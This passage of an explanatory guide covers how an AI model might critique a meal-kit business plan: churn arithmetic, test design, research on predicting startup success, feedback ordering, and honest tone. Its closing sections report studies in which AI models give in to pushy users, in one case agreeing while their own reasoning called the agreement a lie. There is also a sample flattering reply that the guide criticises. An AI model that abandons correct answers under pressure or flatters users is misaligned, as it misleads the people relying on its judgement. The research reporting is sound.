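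McCarthy suggested a different fix for Blue Apron. He advised it to aim its marketing at people who resembled its best customers, which would lower the acquisition cost and bring in subscribers who stayed longer. He admitted that this would make the company smaller. That is a serious drawback for a company about to sell shares, but hardly one for a founder who wants to earn a living in one city. If a gym or an apartment building referred its members or tenants and that cut the acquisition cost to $40, the founder could lose 20% of subscribers a month and still earn $18 on each subscriber.

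### Turning the flaw into a test

National figures can show that 5% is doubtful, but not what this founder's customers will do. The founder can find out by selling to some of them. After two months, 64% of customers remain at 20% monthly churn, and 81% remain at 10%.

Twenty customers are enough to cast doubt on the 5% figure, but too few to reliably distinguish 10% from 20%. At those rates, the expected numbers remaining are about 16 and 13, and chance can easily move either number by two or three. With sixty customers, the expected numbers are about 49 and 38, and the likely ranges overlap much less.

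| Customers in the trial | Continue if this many still order | Chance of continuing when churn is 20% | Chance of stopping when churn is 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 15 or more | 22% | 16% |
| 60 | 44 or more | 8% | 5% |

Winning sixty customers at $150 each would cost $9,000, which is less than the $13,000 that one month of the full launch costs, including living expenses. Even at 20% churn, the boxes would bring in about $2,800 over the two months, which could go towards renting a kitchen by the hour. Packing sixty boxes a week alongside a job is hard, so the founder may need to pay a helper.

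The customers have to be strangers. They should pay the full price, or the founder should start counting after any introductory discount ends. Recording how many boxes each customer orders would also help show how often customers skip weeks.

The founder doesn't need to spend all $9,000 at once. If the first $3,000 brings in 75 customers, the $40 estimate was right and the trial already has more people than it needs. If it brings in 20, the founder learns within a few weeks that the estimate was wrong.

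Like the scientifically trained founders in Italy, this founder should decide before the first delivery what each result will mean. Someone who ends up with 41 customers out of 60 can always blame the holidays or a bad week of recipes, especially after spending $9,000 to get there. A written rule might look like this:

- If fewer than 44 of the 60 are still ordering after two months, don't launch this version.
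- If 44 or more are still ordering but new customers cost around $150, keep the job and try a price of $40.
- If 44 or more are still ordering and new customers cost around $40, the plan's main assumptions are close enough to start planning a launch.

The second line matters because keeping customers isn't enough on its own. At 10% churn and an acquisition cost of $150 per customer, the founder needs about 818 subscribers to cover fixed costs. Acquiring that many would cost about $122,700, which is more than the savings. At $40 a box, the same churn leaves about $28 per subscriber, so 318 would be enough.

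The calculation treats churn as constant, which it rarely is. *e-Profits* notes that long-standing customers are generally less likely to leave, and the meal-kit companies lost the largest share of their customers in the first month. A business could therefore fail the test because of a bad first month and still keep its remaining customers for a long time. The founder can check this cheaply by continuing to deliver to those who stay, since the business has already paid to acquire them. But after the first month, the meal-kit companies with complete figures still lost an average of about 14% to 22% of their remaining customers each month.

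### Flaws that don't show up in the numbers

A plan can fail even if its calculations are all correct, because nobody wants the product. The investors on *Dragons' Den* treated it as a fatal flaw if a founder couldn't identify a first customer. Praise from friends doesn't count, since they can praise a product without buying it. Advance payments are better evidence, and for products sold to companies, Deutsch and Lévesque suggest a signed letter of intent.

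Results from HelloFresh, the largest meal-kit company, are weak evidence about demand in the wider market. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 11.3% lower than a year earlier, after adjusting for exchange rates (dpa-AFX, *HelloFresh Q3 Revenue Down 11.3% YoY*, 2026), and *HelloFresh SE* (2026), an analyst's note, reports that orders fell 17.9%. People may be tiring of meal kits, or only of HelloFresh. In either case, the founder shouldn't count on a growing market to make up for a weak offer.

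The Canadian centre's 37 factors include legality and dependence, which also don't show up in a spreadsheet. The dinner-kit founder may need a licensed kitchen, and offering free meals, the usual way to attract customers, carries legal risk. RetailWire reports that Oregon's Department of Justice settled with HelloFresh in November 2025 after finding that it had advertised "free" meals that weren't free. Most legal problems can be fixed if the founder finds them early, but they are decisive if the business makes money only by breaking the law.

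Dependence means one outside party can stop the business or take its profit. Suppose a single courier delivers every box. If it raises its price by $2, the margin falls from $6 to $4 and the founder needs about 587 subscribers instead of 375, even if the plan's churn and acquisition cost are right. A $6 increase leaves no margin. The assistant should ask who else could do the deliveries and what they would charge.

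A market-share estimate can hide a lack of demand. Blue Apron's filing referred to a grocery market worth $781.5 billion, according to Fortune. Even 1% of that would be $7.8 billion, nearly ten times the company's 2016 sales. The dinner-kit founder might write that a million people live in the city and only 1% need to subscribe. That doesn't explain how 10,000 people would hear about the kits or why they would pay for them. If winning each subscriber costs $150, winning 10,000 would cost $1.5 million. Estimating subscribers from the advertising budget instead would give the founder a number they can check.

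### Imagining that the plan has failed

Many of these flaws depend on things only the founder knows, such as a courier's habit of turning up late. A *premortem* can bring them out. The psychologist Gary Klein described it in 2007 as a team exercise in which everyone imagines that the plan has already failed, spends a few minutes writing down why, and then reads the reasons aloud. If the founder has only an AI assistant to talk to, the assistant could write, "It's a year from now and the dinner-kit business has closed. What happened?" The founder should answer first, because a polished list from the assistant would probably steer the founder's answers.

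The evidence for premortems is thin. The 1989 study that Klein relied on, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, measured how many reasons people gave for an event and of what kind, not whether the reasons were correct. Yet Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The benefit also seems to have come from treating the outcome as certain rather than from looking back on it, so asking why the business will close might work just as well as imagining that it already has.

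In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked people to evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways. Losing confidence could help an overconfident founder, but it would do harm if the plan was good. The study also didn't test whether anyone's plan improved. In a separate study, thinking through good and bad scenarios before forecasting sales didn't make American business owners' forecasts more accurate.

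A premortem takes ten minutes, so it may be worth trying despite the weak evidence. The main danger is that it produces another long list. Suppose the founder writes that customers got bored by March, the courier quit, and the photographs looked amateurish. Boredom would show up as churn, so the trial with sixty customers will test it. The founder can ask a second courier for a quote this week and leave the photographs for later.

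## How far an assistant can trust its own verdict

An assistant can be certain that the dinner-kit business loses money if each subscriber brings in $26 a month and replacing those who leave costs $30 a month per subscriber. The assistant can be much less certain that 20% of subscribers will leave, or that this founder will fail. People who judge new businesses for a living often can't tell which ones will succeed, and the evidence on whether AI does better is mixed.

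### Experts who read about the business

Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, tested experts' judgement using records from MIT's free mentoring service for would-be founders. A staff member summarised each idea in a standard format and sent it to the mentors, on average 144 experienced entrepreneurs and executives. The mentors decided whether to volunteer without meeting the founder, and about six usually volunteered. Founders never learned how many had volunteered, so the number couldn't encourage them or put them off.

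About 22% of the 652 ideas eventually led to regular sales. Ideas that drew one standard deviation more interest from mentors were 3.8 percentage points more likely to reach sales. The final version of the study, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, which covers 537 ventures, found that the experts could tell better ideas from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer websites and apps, or business software. Perhaps it is easier to see that a medical device solves a real problem than to guess whether people will like an app. Dinner kits are a consumer product, so they fall in the second group.

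Much of the predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in a venture's industry. Scott and colleagues suggest that pooling many different opinions produced it. An assistant offers only one opinion, and asking it the same question ten times is unlikely to be as good as asking ten people. The mentors were also choosing whom to help, which isn't quite the same as predicting sales, because a sound business can be dull to work on.

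The organisers of a large Nigerian business plan competition asked their judges to predict success. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone compared the judges' scores with what had happened to 2,128 firms three years later. The judges spent 30 to 45 minutes on each plan, and the plans averaged 13,000 words plus spreadsheets. Their scores didn't predict which firms would survive or how much they would sell or earn. Among the winners, firms with higher scores employed more people, but they had also received larger grants, which may explain the difference.

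One part of the score, the mark for the owner's management ability, did better. It predicted survival, employment, sales and profits among firms that didn't win, but none of these among the winners.

Machine learning didn't help much either. Models given 566 facts about each applicant were no more accurate overall than simple ones that used a few, such as age, sex and reasoning ability. The best models identified only about 20% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth, compared with the roughly 10% that picking a tenth of the firms at random would have found.

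All these firms had passed a first round that cut 23,844 applications to 6,000, so the study mainly shows how hard it is to rank reasonable plans, and judges may still be able to recognise a hopeless one. The Canadian analysts, who judged 79% of inventions correctly, may have had an easier task because nobody had screened their clients first.

Luck also affected which firms survived in Nigeria. The grants averaged almost $50,000 and made firms more likely to survive. The organisers drew 720 of the 1,200 winners at random from the semi-finalists, so even a judge who read the plans perfectly couldn't have predicted who would win the draw.

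### How VCBench tests AI

Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) created *VCBench*, a public test of whether AI models can pick successful founders. They collected the career histories of 9,000 founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018, and kept only what was known before each company began. They removed names, employers, places and dates, and replaced each university with its position in a world ranking and the length of each job with a range of years.

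A founder counts as successful if their latest company went public or was sold at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million from investors. A founder counts as unsuccessful if the company raised $100,000 to $4 million at the start but did not sell, go public or raise substantial further funding within eight years. By this definition, a founder whose dinner-kit business paid them well for eight years would count as unsuccessful.

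Each model reads a profile and predicts success or failure. *Precision* is the share of the model's picks that succeeded, and *recall* is the share of all successful founders that it picked. VCBench combines them in a score called F₀.₅, which gives precision more weight because backing a bad company costs an investor money:

F₀.₅ = (1.25 × precision × recall) ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

The last column below is a rough estimate from the other figures.

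| Model | Precision | Recall | F₀.₅ | Founders picked, out of 9,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 25.1% | 450 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 15.1% | 4,400 |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 16.2% | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 11.8% | 40 |

GPT-5 made more accurate picks than GPT-4o, but so few that it scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked about half the founders. The ranking therefore depends partly on how readily a model picks founders, which matters a lot to a founder asking about one plan.

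Of the 9,000 founders in the dataset, 810 (9%) were successful, but the researchers put the real success rate for such companies at 1.9%. They included more successes because the real rate would have produced only 171, too few for a stable comparison. The start-up programme Y Combinator picks successes 3.2% of the time. Leading venture capital firms do so 5.6% of the time, which is 2.9 times the real rate. GPT-4o's precision is 3.2 times the rate in the dataset, and on that basis the researchers say that it outperformed the leading firms.

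They also warn that these multiples may not hold at the real success rate of 1.9%. If GPT-4o picked the same shares of successful and unsuccessful founders at that rate, about 7% of its picks would be right, instead of 29%. In *Rule Forest*, Griffin, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at the real rate with two other OpenAI models, and about 8% of the models' picks were right. A scorecard of yes-or-no questions written by a model reached 10%. Eight questions from an experienced investor raised that to 16%, though the improvement could be due to chance.

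These figures are higher than the investors' 5.6%, but investors can choose only among founders who approach them, and they compete with each other for the best ones. About nine in ten of the founders the models picked still didn't succeed.

Ihlamur (2026), in *When Career Data Runs Out*, tried more than 120 ways of improving predictions of founder success and kept reaching the same limit. In the public half of the data, 23% of founders who had already sold a company or taken one public succeeded, compared with 8.5% of those who hadn't. But about 84% of the successful founders had no such record, and their careers looked just like those of founders who failed. In the final test, the model identified 73 of the 405 successful founders and wrongly picked 151 others. Ihlamur argues that the missing information includes the quality of the idea, the timing and the team.

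The limit may be slightly less firm than Ihlamur suggests. *From Ideas to Actions* (Qu, 2026) reports that a system trained specifically for VCBench leads its public ranking with 36.6%, compared with Ihlamur's 28.1%. The best general-purpose model on the list is still GPT-4o, with 25.7%.

### Models that judge the idea

An assistant reading a business plan has some of the information that VCBench leaves out. Qu built a system that judges the idea and ignores the founder's career. It sets out the proposal's customers, revenue and costs, then checks public sources to see whether the market has room and whether rivals could copy the idea. On 198 companies that Qu held out from the sample used to set it up, the system's F₀.₅ was 54%. Across both samples, a language model alone scored 27%.

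About 24% of these companies had succeeded, so calling every one a success would have scored 28%, and the plain model did no better. The checks seem to have helped, but the descriptions could include text from companies' present-day websites, which may reveal whether they succeeded. Qu's system also approves an idea that does well on one check and fails the other, so it could easily approve a plan with a decisive flaw.

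*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested models on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, so the outcomes were not yet known. The models compared the projects two at a time and predicted which would raise more. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, while the best of 346 managers and three trained investors managed roughly 60%. The models did somewhat worse on a second set of 26 projects.

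This is the strongest evidence that AI can judge a new product better than people can. But a Kickstarter campaign measures how many people want to buy something once, after seeing an attractive page. A similar skill might help predict how many people would order a first dinner kit, but not how many would still be ordering in March. Ranking two projects is also easier than saying whether either will make money.

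Models have done much worse when given only numbers. In *PHBench* (2026), they used anonymous figures from product launches to predict which companies would raise a Series A, usually the first large round of venture capital. Of the 50 launches that Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked highest, two were by companies that did, compared with five for a simple statistical formula and eight for a combination of models trained on earlier launches.

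### Why reported accuracy is often too high

A model that seems to predict a company's future may only be recalling it. Chen and colleagues repeated part of their test with the founders' names hidden but the other details left in. OpenAI's o3 nearly doubled its score, from 20.9% to 39.6%. The richer profiles may have helped, but the researchers think the score rose mainly because the model recognised the founders. In another trial, o3 searched the web and took under two minutes to identify a biotechnology founder from two past jobs.

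Hindsight can also enter through the data. *CrunchLLM* (Sadia and Cheng, 2025) reports 89% accuracy in predicting which companies would go public or be acquired. But the model's inputs included how much money each company had raised, how many investors it had, and how many executives, all as of June 2025. Many of the successful companies had raised that money and hired those people on the way to success. For a founder who has only a plan, nearly every field would be zero.

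Sadia and Cheng also used equal numbers of successes and failures. With that mix, their precision of 83% and recall of 82% imply an accuracy of about 83%, not 89%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. If only one company in ten succeeded, the model's precision would fall to about 35%, because there would be many more failures for it to mistake for successes.

These problems are common. Jafari, Mobini Dehkordi and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing the Crystal Ball*, reviewed 57 studies that used AI to predict how startups would do. Funding history was an input in 68% of them, and only a minority took explicit steps to keep later information out. The studies also used different definitions of success, so their accuracy figures can't safely be compared.

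### What forecasting contests show

AI systems are now excellent at general forecasting. In September 2026, they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines and had never been won by an AI (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

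The same systems may not be able to predict how a founder's business will turn out. Contest questions settle within months, so developers soon learn which forecasts were wrong and can improve their systems. By VCBench's eight-year standard, nobody could finish scoring a forecast about a company founded today until 2034. *YC Bench* (2026) shortens this wait to months by scoring startups on early signs of sales and public attention. But its first edition had sales and growth data for only 11 startups, and early attention may not last.

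Contest questions are also mostly about public events covered in the news, whereas nobody has written about this founder's customers. And the founder can act on the forecast. If the assistant predicts failure at $36 a box and the founder raises the price to $40, the business may survive because of the warning, and the warning will then look like a mistake.

An assistant can use its forecasting ability better by asking smaller questions. It may take years to learn whether a business will succeed, but a trial can show how many of sixty customers are still ordering after two months, before the founder has risked much. The assistant should write down its estimate before the trial so that the founder can see how accurate it was.

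### How firmly to state each claim

How confident the assistant should sound depends on the kind of claim. One critique can contain claims that are certain and others that are little better than guesses.

| Claim | How to state it | In the dinner-kit plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | As a fact, with its assumptions | "At 20% churn and $150 per new customer, you lose $4 a month on every subscriber." |
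| Law and other checkable facts | As a fact, once the assistant has looked it up | "The city's current rules require a licensed kitchen." |
| Demand | As a range, with the evidence for it | "Judging by other meal-kit companies, I'd expect 10% to 24% of subscribers to leave each month." |
| Execution | As a range or a condition | "This works only if you can pack 60 boxes a week alongside your job." |
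| Overall success | As a broad range, if at all | "About half of businesses like this close within five years, and I can't say which half yours would be in." |

The result of a calculation is right only if the figures are, so the assistant has to judge its arithmetic and its figures separately. It can be sure that each subscriber loses the business $4 a month at those rates while being unsure about the rates. It should be equally careful with the law, because a rule it remembers may be out of date or apply only in another city. If it can't find the current rule, it should tell the founder whom to ask.

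The assistant can say with some confidence that 375 subscribers, the break-even number implied by the founder's own figures, is too low, even though its churn estimate ranges widely, from 10% to 24%. The low end allows for a local business that keeps its customers longer than the national companies do. If each new customer costs $94, as Blue Apron's did, the founder would need about 540 subscribers to cover fixed costs at 10% churn and about 2,600 at 24%. The assistant can't say which is closer, but both are well above 375.

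The assistant should also say what would change its mind, in terms specific enough for the founder to check. For example, it might say, "If at least 44 of 60 strangers are still ordering after two months, and each cost about $40 to win, I'd withdraw this objection." If it can't name any result that would change its verdict, it is probably claiming to know more than it does.

An assistant can still be definite about some flaws, despite the experts' poor record. The Nigerian judges couldn't tell which of many reasonable plans would do best, but that doesn't make a loss of $4 per subscriber any less certain. An assistant that finds a loss like that should tell the founder about it instead of saying "nobody can predict these things."

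### Good ideas that experts rejected

A founder who hears bad news may answer that experts once rejected Airbnb. In 2015, its co-founder Brian Chesky published emails from investors who had turned the company down in 2008, when they could have bought a tenth of it for $150,000. There are other stories like this, because venture capitalists look at around a hundred companies for each one they back and are bound to reject some that later do very well.

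But nobody can tell from these stories how often rejected ideas succeed, because they leave out the rejected ideas that failed. Ihlamur's test includes both. The model passed over 4,276 founders. Of these, 332 succeeded and could have become stories like these, but the other 3,944 didn't. The founders it passed over therefore succeeded only slightly less often than founders in the test overall, at 7.8% compared with 9%.

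Other rejections are more informative. The Canadian analysts examined each invention and could name its faults, and only about 7% of the inventors who continued against their advice ever made a sale.

The reason for a rejection therefore matters more than the rejection itself. One investor who turned down Airbnb thought the market was too small, which is a judgement about demand, and experts often get those wrong. If the dinner-kit founder mentions Airbnb, the assistant should agree that its own estimate of churn could be wrong too, and that a trial would show whether it is. If the trial confirms 20% churn and $150 per new customer, Airbnb's example is no longer relevant, because the business will lose $4 a month on every subscriber.

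## Writing the critique and answering objections

By this point the assistant has a flaw to report, a fair idea of how sure it is and a test to suggest. It has to put these into a reply that the dinner-kit founder can use before Friday. This order works well:

1. The verdict on the decision at hand
2. The decisive flaw and the reasoning behind it
3. What is sound and worth keeping
4. How sure the assistant is
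5. The next test

The founder is deciding whether to resign on Friday, and "dinner kits are a promising idea" doesn't answer that question. If the assistant respectfully lays out its reasoning and leaves the conclusion to the founder, someone who hopes for encouragement may take the first favourable paragraph as the answer and skim the rest. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models handle pressure from users, counts it as a failure if a model opens with "the draft looks good" and puts a serious objection among minor edits.

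The reasoning comes straight after the verdict so that the founder can check it. The strengths come next because they show what to keep when repairing the plan. If nothing is sound, the assistant should skip this part rather than invent a compliment.

The critique is clearer if the assistant states in one place which parts are certain and which aren't. Hedging every sentence would make the arithmetic sound as doubtful as the churn estimate, and opening with "I could be wrong" would invite the founder to ignore what follows. The test goes last because it gives the founder something to do next.

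### Praise first or verdict first?

Many managers learn to put criticism between two compliments, a method known as the feedback sandwich. The evidence for it is mixed, and most of it comes from studies of students.

The best case for starting with praise is Kinne's *Good or Bad News First?* (2023). Students in Munich answered practice questions before an exam, then learned which topic was their best and which was their worst, in random order. Those who heard the good news first were more motivated to study, while those who heard the bad news first lost motivation and didn't regain it after the good news. But the order didn't significantly change what students believed about their performance, and both groups planned to study their weak topic more. Exam results didn't differ significantly overall, although students whose weak topic came up did better if they had heard the good news first.

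An exam candidate needs motivation to keep going, but the founder already has plenty, and more could do harm if it makes resigning on Friday feel safer.

Prochazka, Ovcari and Durinik (2020), in *Sandwich feedback*, found a benefit for the full sandwich. They gave 91 students maths problems, followed by corrections alone, the same corrections between two general compliments, or no feedback. The students who got compliments prepared for longer and solved more problems in the next round. However, the compliments were unrelated to how well the students had done, so an honest assistant couldn't copy them.

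Two other studies found no such benefit. In *Feedback sandwiches affect perceptions but not performance*, two groups of medical students (20 and 350 people) believed that the sandwich improved their later work, but there was no evidence that it did. Henley and DiGennaro Reed (2015), in *Should You Order the Feedback Sandwich?*, timed students on office tasks such as folding brochures. When feedback followed the task, average speed rose 3% if the criticism came first, fell 1% with a sandwich and fell 14% if the criticism came last. But that group had only four students, and the sandwich worked best for two of them.

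In Ivey Business School's *Why it's time to take the compliment sandwich off the menu* (2025), the management researcher Karen MacMillan argues that people learn to hear an opening compliment as a warning, so they ignore the praise and resent the criticism. This is more persuasive than MacMillan's claim that the research clearly shows compliments don't soften criticism, which overstates the evidence, given Prochazka's result.

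These studies don't settle whether to start with the verdict or the plan's strengths, so the order should depend on the decision the founder faces. A founder who plans to resign in three days should hear the verdict first. If the founder had no deadline and the plan needed only a higher price, it would be reasonable to start with the strengths.

### Criticising the plan without judging the person

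In 1996, Kluger and DeNisi combined the results of 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on a task and people who didn't. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but it made performance worse in more than a third of cases. Telling people they had failed and telling them they had succeeded had similar effects on average. Feedback was less effective when it drew attention from the task to the person's sense of self.

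By that account, telling a founder "you're a born entrepreneur" carries a similar risk to "you're not cut out for this", because both make the conversation about the founder's worth. A comment like "You'd need 1,250 subscribers" keeps the conversation about the plan. The meta-analysis measured performance on tasks, though, so its findings may not apply when the best response to a flawed plan is to drop it.

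*Wise feedback* addresses what criticism implies about the person. The critic explains that the comments reflect high standards and a belief that the person can meet them. *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) tested this on 44 seventh-graders, half of them African American and half White. Teachers criticised the pupils' essays, and the researchers attached one of two handwritten notes at random. One note said the teacher had "very high expectations" and knew the pupil could reach them. The other said only that the comments were feedback on the paper.

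Among African American pupils, 64% of those who got the encouraging note revised their essay (seven of 11), compared with 27% of those who got the plain one (three of 11). Adjusting for differences such as first-draft scores widened the gap to 71% compared with 17%, but the groups were tiny. White pupils also revised more often with the encouraging note (82% compared with 64%), but that gap could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, the note improved the quality of the final drafts.

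*Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024), which describes itself as the first conceptual replication, tried a similar message on 94 undergraduates and did not reproduce the effect. Those students already trusted their university and teachers, which may explain the failure, since the original effect was strongest among African American pupils who distrusted their school. We would also expect this failure if luck had inflated the original result.

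Yeager and colleagues left out pupils with very low grades because the note would have sounded insincere to them. An assistant that has read only one message from a founder would also risk sounding insincere if it wrote "I know you can do this", because it would be guessing. It can honestly say that it was strict because the founder's savings are at stake, and name something the founder has already done well.

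Precise wording helps too. In *Performance-Feedback*, Benoît, Perry and Reuben (2026) had volunteers grade short essays and write comments. Comments that the writer would see on essays graded 2 out of 5 were as positive as confidential comments on essays graded 3. Writers seemed to expect this kindness and allow for it. So a founder may discount "a solid start", or suspect that "needs some work" is a polite way of saying "hopeless". A number needs less interpretation. In the study, more concrete advice also led to larger improvements when writers revised their essays.

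### Three replies to the same founder

Here is a flattering reply to the dinner-kit plan:

> What an exciting idea! You've thought of everything, and people who live alone are crying out for this. You only need 375 subscribers to cover your fixed costs. I'd keep an eye on churn as you grow. I'd hand in that letter on Friday and not look back!

The first sentence would suit any plan. The second is false, because the founder hasn't allowed for skipped weeks, and nothing in the plan shows strong demand for the kits. The figure of 375 is the most misleading part, because the assistant hasn't checked the churn and acquisition cost behind it. The remark about churn mentions the flaw but lets the founder put off dealing with it until after the launch. The last sentence makes the founder's decision for them, based on the sentences before it.

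A needlessly harsh reply might look like this:

> This is a fantasy. Anyone who'd done an hour of research would know that meal kits don't work. You'll lose 20% of your customers every month. You're obviously not ready to run a business. Keep your job.

The word "fantasy" gives the founder no claim to check. The second sentence insults the founder's diligence and is wrong, since some meal-kit companies have lasted for years. The third contains the one useful number, but states an estimate as a fact and doesn't explain why the number matters. In the fourth, the assistant judges a person it doesn't know. "Keep your job" may be good advice for now, but it's an order, and it leaves out the test that could show whether the advice is still right in two months.

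The good reply is longer because it gives reasons.

| Line | Comment |
| --- | --- |
| "Friday is close, so I'll start with what matters most: these numbers aren't strong enough to resign on yet." | The verdict is about the numbers and answers the founder's actual decision. Mentioning Friday shows that the assistant has noticed what is at stake. |
| "You've assumed that 5% of customers leave each month and that a new one costs $40. Several national meal-kit companies lost 16% to 24% a month, and Blue Apron reported spending $94 per customer." | The founder can look up both comparisons. |
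| "At 20% and $94, you'd need 1,250 subscribers to cover your fixed costs, not 375. At 20% and $150, you'd lose $4 a month on every subscriber, however many you had." | This is the decisive flaw, measured against the founder's own 375. |
| "Your price leaves $6 a box after food, packing and delivery, and starting in one city makes the idea cheap to test. I'd keep both." | The praise is specific and true, and it comes too late to be mistaken for the verdict. |
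| "I'm sure of the arithmetic but not of how your customers will behave. They may stay longer than most, but even at 10% a month and $94 each, you'd need about 540." | The founder learns which part is open to argument, and that a better figure still wouldn't rescue the plan as written. |
| "Could the resignation wait while you sell to 60 strangers at full price? If at least 44 are still ordering after two months, and each cost about $40 to win, I'd withdraw this objection." | The question leaves the choice with the founder, and the second sentence commits the assistant to a result that would change its mind. |
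| "I've been strict because your savings depend on this. You've costed the boxes in detail, so I think you can run this test well, and I can help you plan it today." | This borrows from wise feedback, but bases the encouragement on something in the plan. |

MacMillan suggests asking people whether they want to hear a criticism before giving it. That works for a manager who raises a subject unprompted, but this founder has already asked what the assistant thinks. Asking permission would mainly let the founder avoid the answer.

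### Being supportive without changing the verdict

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if the user expresses a belief or preference, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less truthful or complete. A founder who writes "Please be supportive" has expressed a preference, which meets the first condition. The assistant can use a warm tone without meeting the other two, but it would meet both if it left out the 1,250 subscribers.

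Researchers at MIT draw a similar line between *verbal* sycophancy, which lies in tone and flattery, and *numerical* sycophancy, where the model moves its figures towards the user's beliefs. LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, reports that they are still testing whether some of the verbal kind could help certain people accept advice. Applied to the dinner-kit reply, the distinction looks like this:

| Plain wording | Gentler, same verdict | Gentler, but a different verdict |
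| --- | --- | --- |
| "These numbers aren't strong enough to resign on yet." | "I know you were hoping to go on Friday, and I'm sorry to say these numbers aren't strong enough to resign on yet." | "There are a few things to firm up as you get going." |
| "You'd need 1,250 subscribers, not 375." | "It's hard to guess churn before you have customers. With a more typical figure, you'd need 1,250 subscribers, not 375." | "You may need somewhat more than 375." |
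| "Could the resignation wait while you run a test?" | "Could the resignation wait while we test this together?" | "A small test might be useful at some point." |

Stock sympathy adds little. Pulipaka and colleagues test a reply's warmth by removing the warm words and asking whether what remains is still addressed to the person who wrote. The mention of Friday would pass this test, but "I hear you, and your feelings are valid" would fail because nothing would remain.

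### When the founder objects

The assistant should change its verdict if the founder offers a new fact or a better argument, because the founder may have spotted a real mistake in its reasoning. Repeating a claim, getting annoyed or citing status shouldn't change the verdict, because none of these is evidence about churn.

Suppose the founder answers, "You're wrong. People who live alone will love this." The assistant should recheck its sums and correct any mistakes. If the sums are right, it could keep its criticism and ask for the evidence that would change it, for example by saying, "They may well love it, but I'm worried about how many will still be ordering in three months. Do you have any evidence on that?"

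The founder then writes, "I asked for support and you're tearing it apart." The assistant can be sorry that the news is unwelcome, but it shouldn't apologise for the verdict, because that would sound like taking it back. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) notes that tests usually don't distinguish a model that holds its position while apologising from one that holds it while pushing back. A founder looking for permission may take the two very differently. The assistant can make its position clear by saying, "I'm sorry this comes so close to Friday. My view of the numbers hasn't changed, and I'd like to help you test them."

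The founder next claims expertise, saying "I've run restaurant kitchens for ten years." The assistant should acknowledge that this experience makes the $30 cost of each box more believable and packing 60 boxes a week more realistic. It should also say that the experience is little help in predicting how many subscribers will cancel, because restaurants don't usually have subscribers.

Finally, the founder mentions that 50 members of a local gym have been buying the kits at full price, and pastes in their orders. After three months, 42 of them are still customers, and they rarely skip a week. At the assistant's estimate of 20% monthly churn, only about 26 would be left. The assistant should say that its estimate was too high for these customers. Their churn is about 6% a month, and allowing for chance, the underlying rate is probably between 3% and 11%.

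At 6% churn and $94 per new customer, the founder needs about 442 subscribers to cover fixed costs, which is much closer to the original 375 than to 1,250. But the gym recommended the kits for free, so the orders don't show what it costs to acquire customers elsewhere. At $94 each, acquiring the other 392 subscribers would cost about $37,000. The assistant might reply, "Your customers stay much longer than I expected, so I withdraw that objection. We still don't know what it costs to reach people outside the gym. Could you spend $3,000 finding out before you resign?"

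### How models behave under pressure

Models often back down even when no gym has instructed them to. Laban and colleagues found in 2024 that models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after being asked "are you sure?" *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the same question changed 4% to 11% of answers, and a false counter-claim changed 15% to 34%. The two studies used different tasks, so the drop doesn't prove that models have improved.

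Longer arguments are harder to withstand. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had an AI play a stubborn, mistaken user who made a new argument in each message, for up to 25 turns. The user held a false factual belief in one set of conversations and a stereotype in the other. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the user's belief as true.

| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
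| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model didn't give the correct answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, which may have affected its own score.

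Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning at the moment it gave in, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of belief. In one conversation, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro eventually agreed, although it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie.

The model weakened its position right after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 22% of plain disagreements. The simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering, so the appeals may not have caused the whole difference. Still, an assistant could find it harder to maintain its critique when a founder says "I've already told my parents" than when the founder makes a bad argument about churn.

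Pulipaka and colleagues tested more recent models in shorter, more ordinary conversations of five user messages each. Across 390 conversations designed to elicit sycophancy, the failure rate was 26% for Grok 4.6, 27% for GPT-6 Astra and 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. About 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a good opening critique is weak evidence of how good the fifth reply will be. The most common failure was abandoning a well-supported position under pressure. Everyday rates are probably lower, because the researchers favoured scenarios on which another model had failed.

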